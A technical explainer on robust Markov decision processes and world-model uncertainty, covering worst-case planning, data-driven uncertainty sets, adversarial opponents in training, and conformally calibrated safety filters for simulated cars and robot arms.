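No efficient general method is known for cases where the opponent's choices in different states depend on each other. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. NP-hard means that a method that always solved this problem in time bounded by a fixed power of its size could be used to solve many other problems within such a bound, including many for which no such method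 is known.

The difficulty arises even when the agent has nothing to decide. Grand-Clément's proof uses the famous puzzle of whether a round trip along one-way roads can visit every town on a map exactly once. In the robust process built from this puzzle, a traveller starts at home, moves along the roads at random and earns 1 at each step that begins at home. The opponent picks the probability of each road and tries to keep the traveller away from home. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1. Grand-Clément adds a rule that the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which links the opponent's choices in different towns.

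Under this rule, the average time between visits home can't exceed the number of towns, n. The worst-case value is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this only if the round trip exists. With five towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is 2.44 if the trip exists and higher if it doesn't. A method that always computed this value quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

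Without the additional rule, the set is rectangular and the floor is easy to compute. But the opponent may then be able to send the traveller round a loop that never returns home, in which case the floor drops to 1.

Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct floor for all possible rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, at least after all mixtures of its members are added. A planner that keeps the links between states therefore needs either further assumptions about the task or a different method.

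### Coupled sets

Uncertainty sets that keep such links are called coupled. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much they can raise the floor. Suppose a river is either high or low each day, and a robot bets on whether tomorrow's level will match today's. A bet on no change pays 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A bet on a change pays 1 or −1. The unknown number p is the probability that the river will be high tomorrow, and it doesn't depend on today's level. With γ = 0.9, the floors are as follows:

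| What the opponent can choose | Robot's floor |
|---|---|
| A separate p for each level and each bet | −10 |
| A separate p for each level | −3.33 |
| One p throughout | at least −2.66 |

If the opponent can choose a separate p for each bet, it makes every bet lose. If it can choose only one p for each level, the robot can bet on no change with probability 2/3, which limits its average loss to 1/3 per day. If p is the same throughout, the robot can also learn. It uses the same mixture for the first two days, then always bets that the next day's level will be the one it saw on the second day. This reduces its worst-case average loss to 1/4 per day from the third day onwards.

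The improvement requires more computation. Grand-Clément proves, using an argument found with OpenAI's ChatGPT, that computing the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard even if the next state always comes from a single unknown distribution. The proof converts a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members all know each other, into a worst-case calculation of this kind.

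The single-distribution case belongs to a wider family, in which every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown ones, called factors. If the reward for a step doesn't depend on the next state, the robust Bellman equation works again and the agent doesn't need to randomise. This is because a factor does the most harm when it favours next states with low values, so the same version of it is worst for every action in every state.

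For the same reason, the links don't raise the floor, which is exactly what it would be if the opponent could choose separately for every state and action within the same ranges. Shared factors can still help indirectly, because an agent with only a few distributions to estimate can pool its data and may justify narrower ranges.

Another way to couple the opponent's choices is to limit how often it can depart from the best guesses. Grand-Clément includes one such family, called "lightning does not strike twice". Suppose the opponent can depart from the best guesses on only one of the robot's two crossings. The floor for taking the ford twice then rises from 7.5 to 9.5, because the opponent can raise the risk to 0.5 only once. The floor for taking the bridge twice rises only from 11.1 to 11.3, because the bridge's range is already narrow.

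To evaluate a plan against this opponent, the planner adds a count of the remaining departures to each state. A limit of k departures multiplies the number of states by k + 1, which is manageable if k is small. If the agent can see when the opponent has used a departure, it can find its best plan by working backwards through the enlarged state space. In real environments the agent can rarely see this, because a single bad crossing doesn't show whether the odds were worse than expected.

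Several policies may share the highest floor under any of these sets, and Abate and colleagues propose a way to choose among them.

### Planning from samples

Value iteration stores a value for every state, which is impossible if the state includes something continuous, such as a robot's exact position. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) avoids this by planning only from the agent's current state. Its algorithm, Robust Sparse Sampling, extends Sparse Sampling, a method from 2002. The planner tries each action C times in a learned simulator, then does the same from each resulting state until it has looked H steps ahead. It then computes the values from the last step back to the present.

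Ordinary Sparse Sampling averages the C sampled values for each action. The robust version calculates the worst case over all distributions within a total variation distance ρ of the simulator's. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the opponent can move up to ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst. To avoid searching every state for the worst one, Shazman and colleagues assume there is a fail state, worth 0, from which the agent never recovers. With ten samples and ρ = 0.2, the robust estimate drops the two highest values and divides the sum of the other eight by ten.

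Shazman and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's floor comes as close as desired to the best possible one if C and H are large enough. The required values don't depend on the number of states, but they can be enormous. Suppose there are three actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and a permitted error of 1. The highest possible return is then 10, and the formula requires 11 steps of lookahead and about 64 million samples for each action at every point in the tree, or roughly 10^91 samples in all.

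Any practical planner has to use a far smaller tree, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this accuracy in practice. But in experiments on two benchmark tasks with inaccurate simulators, the robust version had substantially fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary Sparse Sampling and earned higher returns.

The set in this method is rectangular by state and action, and the opponent can send the agent to the fail state after any action, even one that looks harmless in the simulator. With ρ = 0.1, waiting on the riverbank carries a 10% risk of failure at each step, and in the worst case even the safest 11-step plan has only about a 31% chance of avoiding the fail state.

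## When the floor holds under a learned model

In the river examples, the robot's ranges were given. An agent that learns its world model has to estimate them from data, and an unlucky sample can leave the true environment outside the uncertainty set. The agent therefore has coverage only with some probability, and its floor holds with at least that probability.

### A guarantee in two lines

Let P* be the true transition probabilities, and let U be a set built by a method that captures P* with probability at least 1 − δ. The floor of a policy π is the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U. The proof that it holds is short:

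1. If P* is in U, then R(π, P*) is one of the numbers in the minimum, so it is at least the floor, whichever policy the planner picks.
2. P* is in U with probability at least 1 − δ, so the floor holds with at least that probability.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) proves the result for a broad class of problems, including some with continuous states. If the set shrinks to a point as data accumulate and some further conditions hold, the floor and the policy's true value both converge to the value of the best policy.

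The nominal model offers no such guarantee. Ramani constructs a small problem in which the model's estimate for its own best plan is a valid bound only half the time when the number of samples is odd. With two samples it is valid 75% of the time, the highest rate for any sample size.

The floor is a lower bound on the expected reward, so a single outcome can fall below it. Grand-Clément points out that the discounted sum of rewards is random. The bridge has a floor of 5.7, but a crossing yields 6 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. The bridge can collapse on up to 5% of crossings without the expected reward falling below 5.7.

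The probability 1 − δ is over the datasets a robot might collect, so it doesn't apply separately to each crossing. If many robots each collected their own data and built 95% sets, up to about one in twenty would have a set that doesn't contain the true model, and the floor for such a robot could be false on every crossing it makes. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) also uses a Bayesian version, which takes the data as fixed and uses a prior to compute the probability that the floor holds.

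### From past crossings to a range

Research on robust Markov decision processes usually takes the uncertainty set as given. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of experience, has to construct this set as part of the problem.

For a single unknown probability, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Suppose the robot has made n independent crossings, each with the same true risk p, and p̂ is the share in which the river swept it away. Then the probability that p̂ and p differ by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives a margin of

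t = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n.

The table applies this margin to the ford and keeps the bridge's range at 0 to 0.05, so the bridge's floor stays at 5.7.

| Ford data | Highest plausible risk | Ford's floor | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loss in 10 crossings | 0.53 | 4.7 | Bridge |
| 2 losses in 20 | 0.40 | 6.0 | Ford |
| 5 losses in 50 | 0.29 | 7.1 | Ford |
| 50 losses in 500 | 0.16 | 8.4 | Ford |

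The best guess is 0.1 in every row, so a best-guess planner would wade each time. The maximin planner wades only after it has enough evidence that the ford is safe. The margin shrinks slowly, because halving it takes four times as many crossings.

Hoeffding's inequality is also crude for rare events. With it, a robot that has never seen the bridge collapse would need 738 crossings to bring the upper limit on the risk down to 5%. An exact calculation needs only 72, since a bridge with a 5% risk of collapse per crossing would survive 72 in a row less than 2.5% of the time.

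An agent that compares several options needs all its ranges to be right. If it has 20 independent ranges, each with 95% coverage, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 64%. The planner may then choose an action because its range is wrong, which is the optimizer's curse again. The usual remedy is to divide δ among the ranges. With two ranges, each is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, and the ford's upper limit after one loss in ten rises from 0.53 to 0.57.

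### Sets for whole probability vectors

Most actions have more than two possible results, so the agent needs a set of probability vectors for each state and action. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a standard construction. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the agent has tried a given action N times in a given state. The set contains every vector p that satisfies

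Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ √((2/N) ln(S·A·2^S/δ)),

where p̂ contains the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets for all states and actions contain the true vectors.

The factor S·A divides δ among the state-action pairs. The factor 2^S is needed because the sum on the left is twice the largest difference between p and p̂ in the probability of any set of states, and the bound has to hold for all 2^S sets.

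With 20 states, three actions and δ = 0.05, the formula excludes nothing until the agent has 11 samples for a state-action pair. Limiting the opponent to moving a tenth of the probability takes 1,048 samples per pair, or about 63,000 in total. The correction for 60 pairs accounts for only about 200 of the 1,048, while the factor 2^S accounts for about 700. Because the samples needed per pair and the number of pairs both grow with the number of states, the total data has to grow roughly with the square of that number.

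### How small errors grow with the horizon

A learned model's small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a long plan. Kearns and Singh proved the classic result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it shows that the error in a policy's value can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact limit. Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share x of the probability in the wrong place at each step. After t steps, the model and the real environment still agree on at least (1 − x)^t of the probability, and only the rest can cause errors. Adding up the discounted errors gives a maximum of

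1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − x)).

The older proof counts a fresh error of x at every step, so over a long horizon it can count more than the entire probability. With x = 1%, the two bounds are as follows:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Older bound on the error | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

A simple example reaches the bound exactly. A machine earns 1 per step, and the model predicts that it will run forever, which would give it a value of 100. The machine actually has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, so its true value is 50.3.

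In robust planning, the opponent can exploit the same effect. To ensure that the gap between a policy's floor and its best-guess value is at most 10% of the highest possible value, the 20-state agent would need about 69,000 samples per pair at γ = 0.9 and about 8.3 million at γ = 0.99. These figures come from worst-case formulas, and many real tasks are more forgiving. For instance, an agent that can recover from a mistake does not lose all its future rewards to one bad step.

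### Sets smaller than a confidence region

Part of this need for data arises because the set is built to do more than the floor requires. A confidence region, meaning a set that contains the true probabilities with a stated confidence, guarantees valid floors for all policies at once, but Petrik and Russell note that the agent will carry out only one.

The opponent's choice matters only through the average value of the next state. The chosen policy's floor is therefore valid if, in each state, the worst average within the set is no higher than the true average, where both averages use the next-state values computed for that policy. A confidence region ensures this for every possible assignment of values, including ones that depend on the unknown true model.

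If the designer knows how the states rank by value, the set can be smaller, because the bound then has to hold only for the S groups made up of the k best states rather than all 2^S groups. In the 20-state example, this cuts the samples needed per pair from 1,048 to 505.

Petrik and Russell propose an algorithm, RSVF, that does not need the ranking. It starts with a guess at the values and uses a Bayesian model to build a small set that is safe for them. It then solves the robust problem, adds the resulting values to its list and rebuilds the set, repeating these steps until the set is safe for the values it produces. The process may never converge, in which case the algorithm can use ordinary Bayesian regions instead. The guarantee covers only the policy that RSVF returns, and it depends on the prior.

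In a test with one action and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell aimed for floors that would hold 95% of the time. Floors from confidence regions never failed in 200 simulated datasets, so they were lower than necessary. RSVF's floors failed about 5% of the time, as intended, and were closer to the true values. On two complete decision problems, a river-swimming task and the control of an animal population, RSVF again gave higher floors than the other robust methods, but none of them failed, so they were still too cautious. Petrik and Russell suspect that this is partly due to the shape of the sets and the assumption of rectangularity.

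### Improving on a policy already in use

Sometimes a designer only needs to know whether a new policy is better than the current one (the baseline). Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true expected return is at least as high as the baseline's. An obvious test is to compare the new policy's floor with the baseline's ceiling, which is the baseline's highest return under any model in the set.

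This test can reject a policy that is certain to be better. In one of their examples, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state where the model is exact. Both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, which pays either 10 or −10. The new policy therefore earns 11 or −9, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and keeps the baseline, even though the new policy earns 1 more in either case.

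Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies under the same model and look for the policy π that maximises

min over P in U of [R(π, P) − R(π_B, P)],

where π_B is the baseline. The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true environment is in the set, that policy is safe.

The best policy may have to randomise. Suppose one change gains 1 under the first of two possible models and nothing under the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average gain of 0.5 under either model.

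Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even for rectangular sets, because the opponent has to use the same model against two policies. A proposed shortcut treats the results of the baseline's own actions as known exactly, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust one. This assumption is reasonable if the data come from running the baseline for a long time, but the safety guarantee then depends on it.

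The shortcut was tested on a model of customers using a website and on a battery used to buy and sell electricity. On the website problem, the best-guess policy could be much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The shortcut changed the baseline's actions only where the model was accurate, and it clearly outperformed the other methods on that problem when samples were small. It also did best in most of the battery tests.

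### Data from other conditions

All these guarantees assume that the data come from the environment where the agent will act. Suppose the robot records five losses in 50 summer crossings and computes a floor of 7.1 for the ford. If the risk is 0.4 in winter, the ford is worth only 6 then. Collecting more summer data would make the error worse, because 500 crossings with the same loss rate would raise the floor to 8.4.

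Ramani's bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first is statistical and vanishes as the data grow and the set shrinks. The second is proportional to the distance between the old and new conditions and remains no matter how much data the agent collects.

A designer can enlarge the set to allow for a change, but has to decide how large a change to expect. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a 20-metre safety margin, set without allowing for a change, covered only 67% of cases after one. Methods that allowed for the change restored the intended coverage but needed margins of 30 to 37 metres.

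The agent can also cause the change itself by acting differently from whoever collected the data. Uncertainty sets built from separate counts for each state and action handle this, because an action the old policy rarely took gets a wide range. If the agent has only an average error for the whole dataset, the floor may not hold, because the new policy may favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

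Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with a fixed world model and 192 recorded movements of real robot arms. They used conformal calibration, which sets error margins from past prediction errors, to build ranges that should contain the result 90% of the time. When they calibrated mostly on small movements and tested mostly on large ones, the ranges contained the result only 55% of the time, even though the model and the physics had not changed.

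Giving more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new movements restored coverage to 91%, but it reduced the 500 calibration examples to the equivalent of about 73. The correction also requires that each movement still have the same consequences and that the old data include every kind of movement the new policy makes.

Safety measures can violate that last condition. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that replaces dangerous actions with recovery actions. If the calibration data contain no recovery actions, the guarantee may fail precisely when the filter intervenes.

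### Places the data never reached

If the agent has never tried an action in some state, it has no data to rule out any result, so the set has to allow them all. The floor is still valid but gives almost no information. A robot that has never used the bridge must assume that the bridge could collapse every time, so its floor is 0.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes a standard measure of this problem, the concentrability coefficient. It compares how often the target policy visits each state with how often that state appears in the data. The larger the coefficient, the more data the agent needs. If the policy visits states that never appear in the data, the coefficient is infinite, and no method can consistently improve the policy without further assumptions.

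One such assumption is that similar situations have similar results, as in the Lipschitz condition that Fonteneau and colleagues used. Another is that anything absent from the data is impossible. Petrik and Russell assumed this in their experiments to keep the Hoeffding sets from getting too large. The assumption makes sense when each action has only a few possible results, but it rules out accidents that have not happened yet, so a robot with no bridge collapses in its data would plan as if bridges cannot collapse.

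### What the state description leaves out

The Markov assumption can fail if the state description omits something that affects the risk. Suppose the ford's risk is 0.02 on most days but 0.5 after rain, which falls before one crossing in six, so the average risk is 0.1. If the robot's state description does not include rain, the robot will estimate from 5,000 crossings that the risk is between about 0.08 and 0.12, a range that contains neither true risk. The ford's floor of 8.8 is correct as an average over all days, but after rain the ford is worth only 5.

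The problem is harder to detect when the data come from someone who knew more than the agent. Suppose a human operator sent robots wading across the ford only on dry days and lost 20 in 1,000 crossings. From the log, the agent calculates that the risk is at most 0.063, which gives the ford a floor of 9.4. But a robot that wades every day faces an average risk of 0.1, so its true expected reward is 9, below the floor. If the log doesn't record rain, the agent can't discover the mistake from it, however many crossings it contains.

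Statisticians call the missing factor an unobserved confounder. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that standard methods give biased estimates of a policy's value when one is present. Sensitivity analysis can instead produce bounds on that value by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced past decisions. The bounds are reliable only if that limit is right, and the limit has to come from knowledge of the subject.

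The state description must be current as well as complete. A robot acting on yesterday's water level has much the same problem as one that cannot see the water. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an observation may be missing, noisy or out of date.

### An environment outside every model

Finally, the true environment may differ from every model the agent can represent. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that this is normal for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than any agent. Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy is on a given list. A strategy that learns to do well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself, so at least one player may face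 an opponent that none of its models describes.

One response is to add an error term to the guarantee to account for the distance between the environment and the nearest model. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves such bounds, with separate terms for limited data and for a wrong model. Appel and Kosoy object that these bounds usually require a model that is nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail badly outside a certain region. Steier lists sharp guarantees under a wrong model as an open problem for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

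Another response, agnostic learning, makes no assumption about the environment and guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning this usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

Appel and Kosoy instead allow each model to describe only part of the world. For each action, a model gives a set of probability distributions. The environment may pick any of them, and its choice can change each time and depend on the past. A household robot could learn fixed probabilities for its own movements and assume only that people's behaviour stays within certain limits. One of the models still has to be true, but this condition is much easier to meet because a model can leave out whatever it cannot predict.

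The agent does not know which model is true, so it has to learn by acting. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret over T rounds, the amount by which its total reward falls short of T times the highest floor the true model allows. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that regret grows roughly with √T, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round about tenfold. Their algorithm is too slow for practical use.

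Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case in which the reward is linear and each action is connected to its average outcome by unknown linear equations. Its regret also grows roughly with √T. They proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

A regret guarantee protects the agent less than a floor does. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent deliberately tries actions it knows nothing about. Otherwise it picks the action with the best worst case, considering only outcomes that already seem possible based on its data. This is optimistic, because the agent treats a danger as real only after seeing evidence of it. The regret bound limits the total loss over many rounds but gives no useful floor for the first few. The theory also assumes that every round starts afresh, so it does not apply to a robot that the river can sweep away permanently.

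## Opponents inside neural world models

Value iteration can find the opponent's most harmful choice exactly, because it only has to sort a list of next states by value. A neural world model has no such list. It typically turns camera images into a few hundred numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. In one of the smaller systems described below, the opponent sets 64 numbers at every step. Even with two possible settings for each number, there would be about 2 × 10^19 combinations to compare.

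Researchers therefore approximate the inner minimum. Some train a second network to play the opponent, and others follow the gradient of the predicted value downhill for a few steps. Both methods can make agents more robust, but neither is certain to find the worst case.

### Training an opponent

Control engineers had long described robust control as a game between a controller and a disturbance. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the classical version, H∞ control, gives strong guarantees but becomes intractable for systems with more than a few dimensions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues replaced the exact solution with learning in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They treated modelling errors as extra forces. If a simulator has the wrong friction, for example, the real robot will move as if something were pushing it. They trained a second network to push the simulated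 robot wherever this did the most harm, while the robot learned to withstand the pushes.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the two networks in turns. The algorithm freezes the agent and trains the opponent to lower the agent's return, then freezes the opponent and trains the agent to raise it. This can fail even in matching pennies, where the agent wins if the two coins match. Suppose the agent plays heads with probability 0.7 and the opponent plays heads with probability 0.6. The coins then match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Against a frozen opponent, the agent gains by playing heads more often, so training raises its probability of heads towards 0.8. But this lowers its worst-case chance of winning, against an opponent who always plays tails, from 0.3 to 0.2. On its next turn the opponent moves towards tails, the agent follows, and the two may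 circle the solution, where both play heads with probability 0.5, without settling on it.

The opponent may also learn faster than the agent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when this happened, a simulated walking robot spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving, where it learned little. They stabilised training by changing the opponent's reward so that it attacked less when the robot was already close to falling. Making the opponent attack harder in those moments destabilised training.

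To test each trained robot, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained a new opponent against it. On the walking task, robots trained with their full method, which also stabilises the value estimates, averaged 300, compared with 258 for the 2017 method. Each average comes from five training runs with a standard deviation of about 50, so the advantage is uncertain. The softened opponent no longer minimises the robot's return, so an opponent that is good for training may be a poor guide to the worst case.

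### An opponent that alters the world model

In 2022, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced RAMBO, which moves the opponent into the world model and learns from a fixed record of experience. The opponent changes the learned model to lower the policy's predicted return, rather than pushing the robot, while a penalty keeps the model close to the data. RAMBO updates the policy and the model in turn. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this procedure isn't guaranteed to converge, and they consider the resulting policies too cautious.

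Their own method treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower. Each policy update includes a correction for how the worst-case model would change in response. In matching pennies, a player using this method would account for the opponent's switch to tails before deciding to play more heads.

The opponent may choose any model whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the best-fitting model, averaged over the data, is at most ε. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a normal distribution keeps its spread but its mean moves by k standard deviations, the divergence is k²/2. Because the limit applies to the average, the opponent can concentrate its changes in a few situations. In a situation that makes up 1% of the data, the divergence can reach 100ε.

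Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of any other policy. As the data grow with ε held fixed, the bound approaches

2√(Cε)/(1 − γ)²,

where C is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly the data match the situations that the other policy would visit. The proof assumes that the true model is in the set and that the algorithm has found the best policy against the worst model.

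The bound is useful only for very small sets. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10. Even in the favourable case C = 1, the bound is below 10 only if ε is less than 0.0025, which corresponds to moving a normal distribution by 0.07 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues also show how to choose ε so that the set contains the true model, but for continuous states, which rarely repeat exactly, the simple form of this result requires many samples of each state-action pair in the data.

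The method achieved the best results on twelve simulated movement tasks with added noise and on three tasks that involve controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. Without noise, it matched the leading methods and outperformed RAMBO. However, the noise in the movement tasks was random, so these tests do not measure how the policies would perform against the worst disturbance of the same size.

### Keeping the opponent plausible

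A designer can limit the force on a simulated robot in newtons, but the numbers in a latent state have no units. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) proposes a way to set limits in latent space, called LUCID. In one example, a robot arm slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg intact or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The world model has no direct measurement of the oil, so it predicts a range of possible next states. LUCID's opponent can shift this prediction towards the bad outcomes.

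The opponent replaces the model's predicted distribution f with another distribution f′, subject to two limits:

- the KL divergence of f′ from f is at most ε
- a next state drawn from f′ has at most a small probability of failing an out-of-distribution test, which checks whether it resembles the states in the training data

The divergence limit lets the opponent change a prediction more where the model is less certain. With ε = 2, it can shift a normally distributed prediction by up to two standard deviations. If the model predicts that the egg will slide 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the opponent can shift that prediction to anywhere from 8 to 12 cm. With a standard deviation of 3 cm, the range is 4 to 16 cm.

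The out-of-distribution test is needed because the opponent searches the model, and searches tend to find a model's errors. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* for planners that improve their actions by following gradients. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking during the search while the true distance did not. A planner based on random sampling showed almost no gap between predicted and true distance on this task. An opponent can exploit the same kinds of errors in the opposite direction, by finding states where the model wrongly predicts disaster.

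Agrawal and colleagues addressed the problem by changing how the model is trained. They looked for small changes to the recorded states and actions that made the model's predictions as bad as possible, then trained the model on the altered examples. After this training, gradient-based planning matched or beat sampling on a range of tasks in a tenth of the time. The method uses an opponent to improve the nominal model, but the planner still relies on the model's single most likely prediction, so the plan has no worst-case value.

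LUCID's test stops the opponent from inventing absurd failures, but it can also rule out real accidents that don't resemble anything in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the opponent cannot produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. As a partial remedy, they train the agent to avoid actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

### Setting the limits by conformal prediction

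LUCID sets both limits by conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to bound future errors. For the divergence limit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect n runs of the robot that played no part in training the model.
2. At each step of each run, compute the divergence between the latent state that the model predicted and the one computed from the next camera image. Keep the largest value from each run.
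3. Sort these n values and set ε to the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted rate of error.

If a new run comes from the same conditions as the n held-out runs, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. With probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, it ranks among the k smallest, so the run's error stays within the limit at every step. For a simulated car, Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, so k was 991 and the limit was the tenth-largest value.

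The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, and whatever distribution its errors follow, though a poor model gets a wide limit. The method keeps only the largest error from each run because the steps within a run depend on one another and cannot be ranked as if they were independent samples.

The method can guarantee less coverage when there are few held-out runs. The real robot arm had only 50, so even a limit set at the largest of the 50 values guarantees at most 50/51, or about 98%. That figure is an average over the sets of runs the researchers might have collected, and any particular set has a 5% chance of producing a limit that covers less than about 94% of future runs.

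The guarantee is also an average over runs, so the limit may fail much more often in some situations than in others. The guarantee may weaken further if new runs differ from the held-out ones. Seo and Bajcsy warn that the opponent can cause this by steering the model's predictions away from the kinds of runs used for calibration.

The same procedure sets the out-of-distribution limit, using a score for how unfamiliar each state looks. Here the guarantee limits how often the test rejects a genuine state, but not how often it accepts an impossible one.

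### A safety filter for a simulated car

Seo and Bajcsy mainly used LUCID to build safety filters. A safety filter lets an existing controller run the robot and overrides it only when its next action looks dangerous. To decide when to step in, the filter computes a safety value for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of min over f′ of E[V(z′)]}.

Here ℓ(z) is a safety margin, which is negative if the robot has already failed, and z′ is the next state drawn from f′. The formula resembles the robust Bellman equation, but it tracks the lowest margin along the way instead of summing rewards. If the value after the controller's proposed action is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the filter instead takes the action with the highest worst-case safety value.

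The opponent is a neural network that takes the model's prediction as input and outputs changes to it. For the car, it changes 32 averages and 32 standard deviations at each step. Seo and Bajcsy train the opponent together with the safety value and the fallback policy, and penalise it for exceeding either limit.

The car drives at a constant speed of 1 metre per second and can only steer. It must stay out of a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres. Hidden disturbances push it by up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction, and the world model receives only images. Because the researchers knew the true physics, they could compute which states were unsafe. They also ran each filter on 1,000 sequences of actions, half of which would end in failure under the worst disturbance.

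| Filter | False alarms | Missed dangers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.000 | 0.337 | 0.218 |
| Worst of ten samples | 0.162 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| LUCID | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.021 |

The filter based on the nominal model never classed a safe state as unsafe, but it missed a third of the dangerous states. The second filter drew ten next states from the model and judged each action by the worst of them. It prevented most failures but classed 16% of the safe states as unsafe. LUCID had the fewest failures and classed few safe states as unsafe. A filter based on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst x% of outcomes, had a failure rate of 0.084 at best.

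Sampling has trouble with rare events. Along any one direction, the worst of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. A result three standard deviations below the mean appears only about once in 740 draws, but a gradient method can search for it directly. In another version of the car task, the disturbance could only reverse the steering, so each action had two possible results and ten samples almost always included both. The sampling filter classified as accurately as LUCID in that version but still had a higher failure rate (0.061 compared with 0.038).

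The results depend heavily on the limits. Seo and Bajcsy changed them one at a time, with the car again facing pushes:

| Version of LUCID | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| No out-of-distribution test | 0.759 | 0.000 |
| Half the divergence limit | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Twice the divergence limit | 0.733 | 0.007 |

Divergence grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the divergence limit lets the opponent move the average prediction only about 41% further. Yet false alarms rose from 2% to 73%. A limit chosen by hand could easily make the filter useless or unsafe, which is a strong reason to calibrate the limit on data.

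### Filters on robot arms

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The friction, weight and bounciness of the sliding block varied from run to run, and the robot could not measure them. One controller failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with a nominal filter, but in 19% with LUCID. Its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. LUCID helped another controller less, reducing failures from 42% to 24% and raising successes from 55% to 63%.

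The version without an out-of-distribution test never completed the task with either controller, and it still failed in 43% of runs with the first. So giving the opponent too much freedom does not always make the robot safer. If nearly every action appears to lead to disaster, the filter can't distinguish the dangerous actions from the safe ones.

Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 settings of the physics. Without a filter, only 10 avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 77 with LUCID. LUCID cut the overall failure rate from 47% to 11%, but mostly by turning failures into unfinished tasks. The success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%, while the share of runs that ended with neither a success nor a failure rose from 20% to 55%.

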